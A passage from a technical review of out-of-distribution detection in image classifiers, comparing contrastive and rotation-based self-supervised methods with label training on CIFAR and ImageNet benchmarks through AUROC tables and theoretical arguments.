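Winkens and colleagues used contrastive learning as an addition to label training. They trained a network for 1,000 passes through the data with the contrastive loss alone, then for another 100 passes (CIFAR-10) or 200 (CIFAR-100) with a combined loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}} + 100\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$$

They also used *label smoothing*, which sets the target for the correct class slightly below 100% and so keeps the features of each class close together. Their outlier score is a form of Mahalanobis distance with a separate covariance for each class. Both the training and the score therefore used class labels.

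The AUROC was 92.9% with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, and 78.3% with the two swapped. The same network, trained on labels alone and using the same score, reached 81.1% and 63.9%. The improvement was largest, at 18 points, on the CIFAR-100 pictures that other classifiers most often confused with CIFAR-10 classes (those with a confusion log probability above −5).

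Label smoothing accounts for much of the gain. With either label smoothing or contrastive training alone, the network reached about 91% when trained on CIFAR-10 and 72% to 74% when trained on CIFAR-100. Adding contrastive training to label smoothing therefore gained about 2 points on CIFAR-10 and 4 to 6 on CIFAR-100. The label-only network was also a weak baseline. Winkens and colleagues list the ordinary softmax score, the oldest detector, at 86.4% and 77.1%, so their method leads it by only 1.2 points on CIFAR-100.

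Rotation prediction with labels scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, 2 points below the contrastive method. But Winkens and colleagues used a ResNet-50 three times as wide as usual. At the normal width, their method scored 89.8%, below rotation prediction, and 74.2% with the datasets swapped. They suggest that a network needs the extra capacity to hold the extra features.

Labels still mattered a great deal for detecting near outliers. When Winkens and colleagues cut the weight on the label loss from 100 to 0.1, the AUROC fell from 92.9% to 88.3% in one direction and from 78.6% to 72.1% in the other. The AUROC for house numbers changed by less than a point.

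They also trained each network five times and compared the outlier scores each run gave the same outlier, expressed as percentiles among ordinary test pictures. For CIFAR-100 outliers, the standard deviation across runs was 21 percentile points for the label-only network and 11 for the full method. They argue that label training produces features useful for near outliers only by chance, so each run learns different ones. This fits the results, but they did not examine the features directly.

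### Treating rotated copies as different pictures

*CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020), short for "contrasting shifted instances", combined contrastive learning with rotation prediction. It treats the four rotated versions of each picture as four different pictures. The network still learns to match two altered copies of an upright frog, but it learns to separate them from a copy of the same frog turned on its side, just as it separates them from a truck. A second output predicts the rotation, as in the 2019 experiments.

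The basic detection score uses the cosine similarity to the closest training picture $x_m$ and the length of the vector, both of which tend to be larger for in-distribution pictures:

$$s(x) = \max_m \, \text{sim}\big(z(x_m), z(x)\big) \cdot \lVert z(x) \rVert$$

A high value indicates a normal picture. For each of the four rotations, the full score adds this value to the network's evidence for the correct rotation. It then sums the results and averages that total over random alterations of the test picture.

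The main version of CSI, which uses no class labels, detected CIFAR-100 outliers with an AUROC of 89.2% after training on CIFAR-10. With the same ResNet-18 architecture, rotation prediction reached 79.0%, and rotations with shifts reached 82.3%. The gap was wider when networks were trained without labels on the 30 ImageNet classes from the 2019 paper and tested on a collection of dog breeds. CSI then reached 97.1% and rotation prediction 77.2%. In their tests with several known classes, Tack and colleagues used only CIFAR-10 and the 30 ImageNet classes as in-distribution data, so they give no figure for detecting CIFAR-10 outliers after training on CIFAR-100.

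Label-free CSI also did better than an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with the softmax score, which reached 85.8%. That lead depends on the baseline figure, which other groups have measured at 88% to 90%. On the ImageNet classes, label-free CSI beat the classifier trained with labels on five of eight outlier sets and lost on three, including pets by 10 points and scenery by 12. A labelled version of CSI scored 90.5% on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, or 92.2% when it averaged its predictions over the four rotations.

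### Which differences should a network ignore?

Tack and colleagues tested the choice of alterations directly. They started with plain contrastive learning in the one-class setting on CIFAR-10, where its mean AUROC was 87.9%. They then added one more alteration, either as something for the network to ignore or as something that makes a different picture, with the extra task of naming it:

| Added alteration | Network learns to ignore it | Network treats it as a different picture |
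|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 76.5 | 94.3 |
| Shuffling pieces of the picture | 73.1 | 90.7 |
| Noise | 85.5 | 89.3 |
| Blur | 88.0 | 89.2 |

Training the network to ignore rotation lowered its detection score by 11 points, while training it to recognize rotation raised the score by 6. A network that ignores how a horse's parts fit together loses information it needs to tell a horse from a deer.

Training a network to ignore some details can help it detect outliers. Removing random cropping lowered the AUROC from 87.9% to 55.7%, and removing colour changes lowered it to 78.8%. Without these changes, the network could probably match the two copies by simple cues, such as an identical patch of blue, without learning much about the object.

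Tack and colleagues choose the alterations by measuring how easily a plain contrastive network can distinguish altered training pictures from unaltered ones. The easiest to distinguish, which were rotation and shuffling on CIFAR-10, work best when treated as different pictures. But the right choice depends on the data. When the training pictures showed textures, which look much the same at any angle, rotation made detection worse and noise improved it.

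In the one-class setting, plain contrastive learning was no better than rotation prediction, which reached 88.6% on its own. Combining the two, as CSI does, raised this to 94.3% but did not improve ordinary classification. A linear probe on features learned from unlabelled CIFAR-10 images was 90.5% accurate after plain contrastive training and 90.2% after CSI, so features that separate the known classes about equally well can differ in how well they reveal unknown ones.

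### Contrastive features and a distance

*SSD* (2021) uses a simpler method without rotations or labels. It trains a ResNet-50 with the plain contrastive loss, scales the features to length one, fits a single Gaussian to the whole training set, and scores an image by its Mahalanobis distance from the centre.

With label-trained features, the relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts almost exactly this quantity because it interferes with detection. The same quantity can be the main signal here because contrastive training makes the features encode differences between individual images, including many unrelated to the known classes.

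The table gives AUROC figures in percent, mostly as the *SSD* paper lists them. A dash means that the comparison has no figure.

| Method | Class labels | CIFAR-10 known, CIFAR-100 outliers | CIFAR-100 known, CIFAR-10 outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation prediction | none | 81.2 | 50.1 |
| CSI | none | 89.2 | – |
| SSD | none | 90.6 | 69.6 |
| Classifier, Mahalanobis distance | training and score | 90.6 | 55.3 |
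| Classifier, softmax score | training | 89.8 | 78.0 |
| Classifier with rotation prediction | training | 90.9 | – |
| Winkens and colleagues | training and score | 92.9 | 78.3 |
| CSI with labels | training | 92.2 | – |
| SSD+ | training | 93.4 | 78.3 |

Among the methods that don't use labels, SSD beats rotation prediction by 9 points with one dataset as the in-distribution set, and by 19 points when the two datasets are swapped, where rotation prediction performs at chance. This is the best evidence that contrastive features are better for detecting near outliers, but it comes from one set of experiments on a single pair of datasets.

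The comparison with supervised learning is less clear. With Mahalanobis distance, SSD ties with the classifier in one direction and leads by 14 points in the other. In that second direction, however, supervised learning gets 78.0% with the softmax score, compared with 55.3% with Mahalanobis distance, which puts it 8 points ahead of SSD. The 55.3% is also unusually low. Ren and colleagues measured 74.9% for a label-trained network in the same direction, which would also beat SSD.

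On ImageNet, SSD's contrastive features did badly on one outlier set, ImageNet-O, scoring 45.2% against 75.5% for the supervised ResNet-50, even though that set is biased against ResNet-50. SSD did much better on STL-10, which has only 5,000 labelled training images. With CIFAR-100 as the outliers, it scored 94.8%, against 84.0% for the supervised network. Training on another 10,000 unlabelled images, which an ordinary classifier can't use directly, raised SSD's score from about 95% to 99.4%.

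SSD's features contain more information about CIFAR-10 outliers than its score uses. When the detector also received five example outliers and subtracted each image's distance to them from its score, the AUROC for separating CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 rose from 69.6% to 78.3%.

SSD+ adds labels through the supervised version of the contrastive loss. In the harder direction, it scored 72.1% with Mahalanobis distance. Only a softmax classifier trained on top of the features reached 78.3%, just 0.3 points above the softmax score of an ordinary classifier.

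### When contrastive features did worse

Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry (2022), in *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection*, compared three ways of training the same ResNet-50. One was ordinary label training, one was the supervised contrastive loss, and one was MoCo, a label-free contrastive method that keeps a queue of earlier pictures to serve as wrong answers. They used two scores: Mahalanobis distance, which uses the class labels, and *kernel density estimation*, which does without them and measures how densely the training features are packed around a test picture. These are the AUROC figures in percent:

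| Known data and outliers | Score | Labels | MoCo, no labels | Supervised contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | Mahalanobis | 87.5 | 78.4 | 90.2 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | Kernel density | 88.3 | 57.6 | 88.2 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | Mahalanobis | 73.1 | 61.4 | 74.6 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | Kernel density | 72.6 | 56.9 | 73.6 |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | Mahalanobis | 89.1 | 90.8 | 95.0 |
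| CIFAR-10, house numbers | Kernel density | 95.0 | 57.4 | 96.2 |

When the score used class labels, features learned without labels were competitive on house numbers but 9 to 12 points behind the ordinary classifier on both near pairs. They did little better than chance, even on house numbers, when the score used no labels.

Keshtmand and colleagues explain that a network trained to separate every picture from every other does not group the known data, so a test picture of a frog may lie about as far from the training frogs as an outlier does. They also found that contrastive features have large variance in several directions, which can help or hurt detection depending on the score. Mahalanobis distance scales down these directions, which may be why it performed better than kernel density estimation.

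These results seem to contradict *SSD*, which reached 90.6% on the first pair without labels, but the training conditions differed. Keshtmand and colleagues trained for 300 passes with a temperature of 0.07, while *SSD* used 500 passes and a temperature of 0.5. In *SSD*'s test on a smaller network, lowering the temperature from 0.5 to 0.1 reduced the AUROC on CIFAR-100 outliers from 89.5% to 85.5%, and lowering it to 0.01 reduced the AUROC to 71.6%. Winkens and colleagues also found that very low temperatures ruined detection. The number of training passes strongly affected detection of CIFAR-100 outliers too, more than detection of easier ones.

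In the 2022 experiments, label-free contrastive features failed easily under settings that a researcher might reasonably choose, and detection of near outliers got worse first. The experiments don't show that these features must fail on near outliers. The supervised contrastive loss was much less fragile, though it used the same temperature.

### What survives under one protocol?

The experiments so far differ in network, training time and score. OpenOOD v1.5, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, removes many of these differences and averages results over two near-outlier datasets for each in-distribution dataset. Every method it tests includes a classifier for the known classes, so rotation prediction and CSI appear in versions that use class labels.

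The table gives the AUROC on near outliers, in percent. The rotation figures are from Zhang and colleagues, and the others are from Denipitiyage and colleagues, who used the same benchmark. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K. LogitNorm modifies supervised training by fixing the length of the logit vector, and it uses no self-supervised task.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
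|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.0 | 80.3 | 83.3 |
| Labels and rotation prediction | 92.7 | 76.4 | 81.6 |
| LogitNorm | 92.3 | 78.5 | 82.7 |
| Outlier exposure | 94.8 | 88.3 | 84.8 |

On CIFAR-10, rotation prediction improves by nearly 5 points on the softmax baseline, a score from 2016 that needs no special training. On the other two datasets, it is 4 points and 2 points worse than the baseline.

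CSI scored 89.5% on CIFAR-10, 1.5 points above the softmax baseline and 3 points below rotation prediction. Nearest-neighbour distance on an ordinary classifier scored 90.6%. CSI's FPR95 was 33.7%, much better than the softmax baseline's 48.2% but about the same as the 34.0% for nearest-neighbour distance. Zhang and colleagues report no result for CSI on ImageNet-200.

This reverses the order from Tack and colleagues' experiments, where CSI beat rotation prediction by 10 points. The obvious difference is the use of labels. Rotation prediction on its own teaches a network little about what separates a cat from a dog, so contrastive training has a lot to add. Once a classifier has learned the classes from labels, much of what contrastive training adds may be redundant.

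The failure on CIFAR-100 probably has to do with the number of known classes. A rotation score flags objects that the network can't orient. A network trained to orient ten kinds of object will often fail on an eleventh, but one trained on a hundred, including cattle and camels, will have little trouble with a horse. The label-free results fit this explanation, since rotation prediction fell from 81.2% with CIFAR-10 as the known data to exactly chance with CIFAR-100. None of these experiments varied the number of classes while holding everything else fixed, which would test the explanation properly.

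Even on CIFAR-10, the gain does not require self-supervised learning, since LogitNorm achieves nearly the same result by changing how the classifier trains on its labels. Outlier exposure beats all of these methods on each dataset, but it learns from real outliers.

### Training on synthetic near outliers

*BootOOD* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) makes near outliers from the training data. It relies on *neural collapse*, a pattern that appears late in training with labels. The features of each class cluster tightly around a centre, and these class centres are equally far from the overall centre and evenly spread around it.

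BootOOD trains an ordinary classifier until this pattern appears. It then picks two pictures from different classes and mixes their features:

$$h_{\text{mix}} = t\,h_i + (1-t)\,h_j, \qquad 0 < t < 1$$

The mixture lies between the two classes, and it also lies closer to the overall centre than either of them. If $m$ is the distance from the overall centre to each class centre and there are $C$ classes, a mixture of two class centres lies at a distance $r$ given by

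$$r^2 = m^2\left[1 - 2t(1-t)\left(1 + \frac{1}{C-1}\right)\right]$$

With ten classes and an equal mixture, $r$ is about 0.67$m$. During the rest of training, an extra output trains the network to place such mixtures at one of several fixed distances inside the ring of known classes. Another term in the loss penalizes mixtures that point towards any class. Wang and colleagues discard the extra output after training and apply a standard score to the classifier.

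The BootOOD paper calls its method "fully self-supervised", but the method needs class labels to train the classifier and to choose images from different classes. Only the outliers are made without human help, so BootOOD is, in the usual terms, supervised learning with synthetic outlier exposure.

BootOOD's reported AUROC on near outliers is 92.4% for CIFAR-10, 83.1% for CIFAR-100 and 84.2% for ImageNet-200. Unlike rotation prediction, it beats the softmax baseline on all three, but each figure comes from a different score: the length of the feature vector for CIFAR-10, the entropy of the prediction for CIFAR-100 and the softmax score for ImageNet-200. Wang and colleagues say they chose the scores on in-distribution validation data, but it is unclear how they could tell which score detects outliers best from data without outliers. With the softmax score throughout, BootOOD gets 89.2%, 82.3%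 and 84.2%, which is only 1 to 2 points above the baseline in the table.

The results for feature length are hard to reconcile. The method trains the network to give outliers shorter feature vectors, but on CIFAR-100 feature length had an AUROC of 43.1%, which is worse than chance. Yet Wang and colleagues also plot feature lengths for CIFAR-100 and describe a clear gap between known pictures and outliers.

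They also report that BootOOD beats outlier exposure on CIFAR-100. But Denipitiyage and colleagues measured outlier exposure at 88.3% on the same benchmark, 5 points above BootOOD's best result, so the claim depends on a much weaker version of outlier exposure.

Mixing features relies on near outliers lying between the known classes. This may be true of an animal that looks partly like a cat and partly like a dog, but in Li and colleagues' network for airplanes, cats and trucks, the features of dogs almost overlapped with those of cats. A mixture of cat and truck features is far from the dog features, and mixing can't supply a feature that the network never learned.

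## Do class labels help or hurt the detection of near outliers?

Networks trained with class labels usually detect near outliers better than networks trained without them, and adding a self-supervised task can help further. Labels cause a network to lose features, but in the experiments so far this has most clearly hurt the detection of far outliers.

### The case that labels remove useful features

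A classifier only needs features that separate its known classes. In the network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, the features of dogs largely overlapped with those of cats. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a theorem about classifiers trained on pictures from a single *domain*, such as X-rays or satellite images.

They assume that a picture $x$ consists of two independent parts: class features $x_y$, which determine the label, and domain features $x_d$, which show what kind of picture it is. A network turns the picture into features $z$, and training minimizes

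$$\mathcal{L} = I(x; z) - \beta\, I(z; y)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, $y$ is the label, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term penalizes information the network keeps about the picture, and the second rewards information it keeps about the class.

The proof covers only features that keep all the information the picture contains about its class. All such features have the same second term, so the best have the smallest first term. These hold only the information needed for the label. Within a single domain, the domain features do not help to predict the label, so the best $z$ contains no information about them ($I(x_d; z) = 0$). For example, the paper suggests that a model might classify Barney, a purple cartoon character, as a dinosaur because it ignores his color.

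The theorem is weaker than it sounds, for three reasons. First, the usual classification loss has no term that penalizes extra information. Yang and colleagues accept that real networks may compress only partly, but argue that even partial compression makes detection unreliable.

Second, full compression would remove much more than domain features. If $z$ holds exactly the information in the label, it encodes only the class name, so the network would also lose information about breed, pose and every other difference within a class, whether the training set had one domain or many.

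Third, the mutual information describes the training data. If every training picture is grey, colour never varies, so no features can carry information about colour in that data. The same network might still respond strongly to its first colour photograph.

### Held-out classes and other domains

Yang and colleagues tested the idea on 11 narrow datasets, including colon tissue, satellite images, playing cards and yoga poses. They held out a random third of the classes in each dataset to use as near outliers, which come from the same domain as the training data. The outliers from other domains included handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and chest X-rays, and most were far from the training data.

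They tested a small version of DINOv2, which had learned its features without labels, both with those features frozen and after fine-tuning on each dataset's class labels. They also trained ResNet-50 networks with labels. The table gives the average AUROC in percent over all the datasets except one of rocks.

| Network | Score | Held-out classes | Other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, frozen | nearest neighbour | 65.1 | 99.6 |
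| DINOv2, fine-tuned on labels | nearest neighbour | 75.8 | 91.0 |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned on labels | nearest neighbour | 76.1 | 91.1 |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned on labels | Mahalanobis distance | 78.4 | 94.4 |
| ResNet-50, supervised contrastive | nearest neighbour | 78.0 | 87.8 |

The first two rows use the same architecture and score. Fine-tuning on labels made DINOv2 about 9 points worse on other domains but 11 points better on held-out classes. So the paper with the strongest theoretical case against labels also has evidence that they help with near outliers. Yang and colleagues explain that frozen features contain plenty of information about the domain but too little about the fine differences between its classes.

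However, fine-tuning gave DINOv2 labels and also let it adapt to pictures of tissue or playing cards. A fairer test would continue DINOv2's label-free training on the same pictures, but the paper doesn't include one.

The results also suggest that domain features often survive label training. A ResNet-50 fine-tuned on colon tissue had an average FPR95 of 53.0% over the eight sets from other domains with the softmax score, and 12.5% with Mahalanobis distance. On kidney tissue, the figures were 76.6% and 3.8%. If the features had lost all their domain information, changing the score could not have recovered it. On food photographs, though, Mahalanobis distance still had an FPR95 of 52.1%, compared with 0.6% for frozen DINOv2, so the features may have lost more domain information there.

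(The paper's abstract gives 53% as the result for handwritten digits. In its detailed results, the softmax figure for digits is 38.2%, and 53.0% is the average over all eight sets.)

The researchers' remedy is to use both kinds of features. A filter based on frozen DINOv2 first rejects pictures that lie too far from the training pictures, with the threshold set to accept 99% of the training pictures themselves. The label-trained network then scores the pictures that pass. With the fine-tuned ResNet-50 and nearest-neighbour distance, the filter raised the AUROC on other domains from 91.1% to 99.2%, while the AUROC on held-out classes barely changed, from 76.1% to 75.8%. The filter worked poorly on the rock dataset, where unusual training pictures, such as one of a marble countertop, pushed the threshold too high.

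### How a second task makes room for outliers

Another argument concerns how many directions the features can use. In *Understanding the Role of Self-Supervised Learning in Out-of-Distribution Detection Task*, Chen, Zhu and Dai (2021) propose that a good detector needs a large overall feature space in which known data occupy a small region, leaving more room for outliers.

Training on class labels restricts the space that features can occupy. The classifier computes each logit by multiplying the features by that class's weight vector, so the loss only pushes features along those vectors. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, gradually removes feature components in other directions. Chen and colleagues prove that if the last step before the classifier is linear, the features of every input, including outliers, end up in the space spanned by the class weights. With ten classes,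 that space has at most ten dimensions.

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the features had 128 dimensions but used only nine. The tenth class direction is roughly the opposite of the other nine combined, so it doesn't add a dimension. If a leopard differs from a cat only outside those nine dimensions, the features don't capture the difference. Adding an output that predicts which of four rotations was applied to the image raised the number of dimensions used to $(10-1) + (4-1) = 12$. In ordinary networks, without the extra linear step, the cutoff between used and unused dimensions was less sharp but in about the same place.

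Rotation prediction also shrank the region that each known class filled. Chen and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar patterns in rotated pictures take up space in the early layers, leaving less for upright ones. They expect this effect only if the altered pictures have clearly different small-scale patterns and the network is wide enough to represent both.

They trained four versions of a CIFAR-10 classifier to separate the two effects. In one, the network processed rotated pictures but was not trained to predict the rotation. The rotated pictures affected only *batch normalization*, which rescales a network's internal values using their average and spread. The figures are percentages, averaged over eight outlier sets.

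| Training | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 90.7 | 43.8 |
| Labels, and predicting one-pixel shifts | 91.8 | 38.5 |
| Labels, with rotated pictures but no rotation task | 94.9 | 21.1 |
| Labels, and predicting rotations | 96.5 | 16.0 |

By their account, the shifts only enlarge the overall space and the unnamed rotations only shrink the known region, while predicting rotations does both.

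All four versions used the plain softmax score. The 2019 experiments changed both the training and the score, so they could not show whether rotation prediction improved the classifier's features. This experiment shows that it can, but about 70% of the gain in AUROC appeared without any rotation task, so most of the gain did not depend on learning an object's orientation.

We can conclude little about near outliers from this evidence, because seven of the eight outlier sets are far from CIFAR-10 and Chen and colleagues report only the average. More dimensions also help only if the outlier differs from the known classes along them. A deer and a horse stand the same way up, so three dimensions for orientation may not separate them.

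By the same argument, the benefit should shrink as the number of classes grows, since three extra dimensions are a large addition to nine but a small one to the 99 that a hundred classes would allow. This fits the benchmark results, where classifiers with rotation prediction beat the softmax baseline on near outliers for CIFAR-10 but not for CIFAR-100 or ImageNet-200.

### The case that labels separate classes from outliers

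The opposite argument is that labels pull each known class together and leave gaps in which outliers can stand out. Du, Sun and Li (2024), in *When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, develop it with a graph:

1. Each node is an altered copy of a training picture, for instance a cropped or recoloured one.
2. Without labels, the edge between two copies is strong if random alterations of a single picture would often produce both. Writing $T(x \mid \bar x)$ for the probability that picture $\bar x$ turns into copy $x$, the edge weight is the average over training pictures
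$$w(x, x') = \mathbb{E}_{\bar x}\big[\,T(x \mid \bar x)\; T(x' \mid \bar x)\,\big]$$
3. Labels add edges between copies of *different* pictures from the same class:
$$w_{\text{lab}}(x, x') = \phi_u\, w(x, x') + \phi_l \sum_{i} \mathbb{E}_{\bar x,\, \bar x' \in \text{class } i}\big[\,T(x \mid \bar x)\; T(x' \mid \bar x')\,\big]$$
The weights $\phi_u$ and $\phi_l$ set the balance between the two kinds of edge.
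4. The features come from the leading eigenvectors of the table of edge weights, after rescaling for the total weight at each node. Each eigenvector gives every node a number, and the leading ones tend to give strongly connected nodes similar numbers. A network can learn equivalent features by minimizing a contrastive loss.
5. An outlier is not in the graph during training. Its features are those that best fit its edges to the known copies.

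A simplified example shows why labels might help. Suppose one eigenvector places cats at 1 and trucks at −1. Without labels, 80% of a cat's edge weight goes to other cats and 20% to trucks, and the proportions for trucks mirror this. The eigenvalue is then $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$. The position of an outlier is its share of edges to cats minus its share to trucks, divided by the eigenvalue. Take a dog whose edges also divide 80/20:

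| Situation | Cat's edges (cats/trucks) | Dog's edges (cats/trucks) | Dog's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 80/20 | 80/20 | 0.6 / 0.6 = 1 |
| Labels add edges between known pictures only | 95/5 | 80/20 | 0.6 / 0.9 = 0.67 |
| Labels add edges for the dog as well | 95/5 | 95/5 | 0.9 / 0.9 = 1 |

Without labels, the dog is in the same place as the cats. In the second row, labels connect the cats more closely to one another and the cats move away from the dog, so a distance score could detect the dog. An outlier with edges divided 50/50 is at 0 in every case, far from both classes, so labels make no difference to it. This is the intuition behind the claim that labels help most with near outliers.

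The third row shows a possible failure, in which labels strengthen the dog's ties to cats as much as the cats' ties to each other, and the dog moves back on top of the cats. Something similar happened in the classifier of airplanes, cats and trucks.

The formula used by Du and colleagues allows labels to add edges for outliers, but in their simulation the values controlling these edges were the same for near and far outliers, and no higher than those between different known classes. The simulation is therefore closer to the second row, which favours labels, than to the third. In the simulation, labels reduced the error on near outliers from 9% to zero, while the error on far outliers was already zero.

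### What the theorem compares

Du and colleagues measure how separable the outliers are with a linear probe that learns to tell known data from outliers. They prove a lower bound on how much labels improve an *upper bound* on the probe's error. In simplified form:

$$\text{improvement} \;\ge\; \frac{C \phi_l}{N+M}\Big[\,1 + \lVert A_{\text{out}} \rVert^2 \big(2N^2 - \lVert A \rVert^2\big)\Big]\, \lVert q \rVert^2$$

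There are $N$ known copies and $M$ outliers, and $C$ is a positive constant. $A_{\text{out}}$ contains the edges between outliers and known copies before labels are added, $A$ contains the edges among known copies, and $q$ measures how strongly the copies connect to the labelled classes. Because $\lVert A \rVert^2$ is always below $2N^2$, the right side grows as the outliers connect more strongly to the known data.

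The right side is also never negative, but this doesn't show that labels always help, because an upper bound can fall while the error itself rises. For example, labels might lower the bound from 40% to 30% while the actual error rises from 5% to 8%.

The proof also extrapolates linearly from the rate of change when labels have zero weight. It therefore describes the effect of adding a very small amount of label information to self-supervised training, but doesn't establish what happens when labels dominate, as in an ordinary classifier.

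### Labels and near outliers on CIFAR

Du and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch, with and without labels. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, labels raised the probe's AUROC from 85.9% to 89.0% on CIFAR-10 outliers and from 99.96% to 99.97% on house numbers.

This is poor evidence that labels help more with near outliers, because the detection of house numbers had almost no room to improve. The probe had also trained on three quarters of the same outlier set, an advantage that no real detector has.

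In a second test, the probe was trained on random web pictures instead. Labels then added 12.3 points on CIFAR-10, the near outliers, and about 6 points on far outliers. But the probe still learned from outliers, so this resembles outlier exposure. When CIFAR-10 was the known data, labels did not help more with near outliers than with far ones. They added 5.8 points on CIFAR-100 and 6.7 on house numbers.

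The most useful test is in the paper's appendix, where nearest-neighbour distance replaces the probe and the detector sees no outliers in advance. These are the AUROC figures in percent:

| Outliers | CIFAR-10 known, no labels | CIFAR-10 known, labels | CIFAR-100 known, no labels | CIFAR-100 known, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other CIFAR set (near) | 82.0 | 90.9 | 58.6 | 74.3 |
| House numbers | 88.1 | 97.8 | 93.9 | 86.3 |
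| Textures | 78.3 | 92.9 | 61.7 | 81.1 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 86.9 | 92.7 | 70.7 | 85.3 |
| LSUN, resized (scenes) | 85.9 | 92.8 | 57.9 | 85.9 |
| LSUN, cropped (scenes) | 93.2 | 95.0 | 75.5 | 83.2 |

Labels clearly improved the detection of near outliers, by 9 points in one direction and 16 in the other. The average gain on the far sets was slightly smaller, at about 8 and 12 points, but it varied widely between sets. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, detection improved by 28 points on resized LSUN but fell by nearly 8 on house numbers. The results are much better evidence that labels help with near outliers than that they help *most* with near outliers.

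How much labels help also depends on how good the label-free network is. *SSD*, which also uses no labels, almost equalled the labelled result here when CIFAR-10 was the known data. With CIFAR-100, it scored 11 points above the unlabelled result. *SSD* used a larger network and trained for longer, so better label-free training might have removed much of the gap between the labelled and unlabelled results.

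### Moving outliers closer by degrees

In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance of Self-Supervised Learning in a Controllable Environment*, Park, Jo and colleagues (2020) studied whether adding a self-supervised task to label training helps more when outliers are closer. They varied the distance directly instead of choosing one near set and one far set.

In the simplest dataset, the known points form a circle in the plane and belong to two classes, and the outliers form a circle whose radius is $r$ times as large. The two circles coincide at $r = 1$, and the largest $r$ is 5.9. The researchers compared a network trained on labels alone with networks that also learned a contrastive task (SimCLR) or a self-distillation task (BYOL).

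When the scores or training methods were based on distance, all the networks detected the farthest circle equally well, but those with a self-supervised task were better at detecting close circles. A benchmark with only far outliers would not have shown this difference. Detectors that did not use distance did not improve as the outliers moved away, which fits the finding that ReLU networks can become very confident far from their training data.

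For photographs, Park and colleagues blended CIFAR pictures with outliers in varying proportions. Self-supervised tasks again tended to help more at small distances, but the effect was small with the softmax score and larger with ODIN. With Mahalanobis distance, BYOL stood out from the other methods. The paper shows these results only as curves, without exact figures for the gains.

Blending is a questionable way to make a near outlier, and the researchers call the assumption behind it debatable. A frog picture with a faint house number over it still shows a frog. When the researchers blended CIFAR-10 pictures with up to 30% of a house-number image, the classifier's accuracy stayed about the same. Flagging such a picture means detecting a change in appearance rather than an unseen class. The points in the plane don't have this problem, but they are much simpler than photographs.

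### Do tighter classes improve detection?

If labels help because they pull each class together, training that does this more directly might help more. Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, compared four ways of learning from labels with the same ResNet-18 architecture:

- *Cross-entropy* is the usual classification loss.
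- *Prototype loss* gives each class a centre and pulls its pictures towards it.
- *Triplet loss* takes a picture $a$, another picture $p$ of the same class and a picture $n$ of a different class. With $D$ as the squared distance between features, the loss is $\max(0,\; D(a,p) - D(a,n) + 1)$, which is zero once $n$ is farther away than $p$ by a margin of 1.
- *Average precision loss* trains the network to rank pictures of a class above all others on that class's score.

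The table gives the AUROC on OpenOOD's near outliers, in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Training loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 88.2 | 80.9 | 83.5 |
| Prototype | 87.9 | 80.0 | 80.8 |
| Triplet | 88.9 | 77.0 | 74.4 |
| Average precision | 88.8 | 79.3 | 82.5 |

Triplet loss does best on CIFAR-10, but by only 0.05 points over average precision loss. On the larger sets of classes, cross-entropy does best and triplet loss worst. Prototype loss, which explicitly pulls each class together, does slightly worse than cross-entropy on all three sets, so tighter classes are evidently not enough to improve near-outlier detection.

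Triplet loss probably fails because the network has not learned the known classes well. Its classification accuracy on ImageNet-200 is 68.1%, compared with 86.7% for cross-entropy. Genç and colleagues suggest that useful triplets are harder to form when there are many classes.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training loss, because each loss has its own outlier score. The triplet network scores each picture by its distance to the nearest training picture, while the others use softmax probabilities or their entropy. All four methods use labels, so the experiment can't show how training with labels compares with self-supervised learning.

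### Labels alone, no labels, or both

Much of the disagreement comes from using different baselines. Chen and colleagues and Park and colleagues compare labels alone with labels plus a self-supervised task, and their results suggest that labels alone miss something useful. Du and colleagues compare self-supervised learning alone with a network that adds labels but keeps the contrastive term, which matches copies of the same picture. Their results suggest that self-supervised learning alone also misses something.

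Class labels can help detect some near outliers and hurt the detection of others. Training with labels teaches a network which differences separate the known classes, while contrastive training preserves differences within those classes. A near outlier might differ from the known data in either way.

The two sides would contradict each other if removing the labels from a network trained with both labels and self-supervision improved near-outlier detection. Winkens and colleagues came close to testing this when they sharply cut the weight of the label loss, and near-outlier detection got worse. The clearest case of the opposite effect is the detection of house numbers with CIFAR-100 as the known data, but house numbers are far outliers.

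It is harder to judge whether labels alone work better than no labels. Label-free features did clearly worse on near outliers in experiments by Keshtmand and colleagues, but *SSD* matched label training on CIFAR-100 outliers without using labels. The two studies used different temperatures and training times, which may matter as much as whether labels were used.

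## Does self-supervised pretraining on large datasets beat supervised pretraining?

Large self-supervised models now detect some near outliers about as well as networks trained on millions of labels, but they are not clearly better. The best overall results on ImageNet come from networks trained first without labels and then with many labels.

Supervised pretraining here usually means training on the labels of ImageNet-21K, which has about 14 million images in roughly 21,000 classes. The self-supervised models were trained on far more images, about 142 million for DINOv2 and 1.7 billion for DINOv3.

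### Pretraining on labels, then fine-tuning

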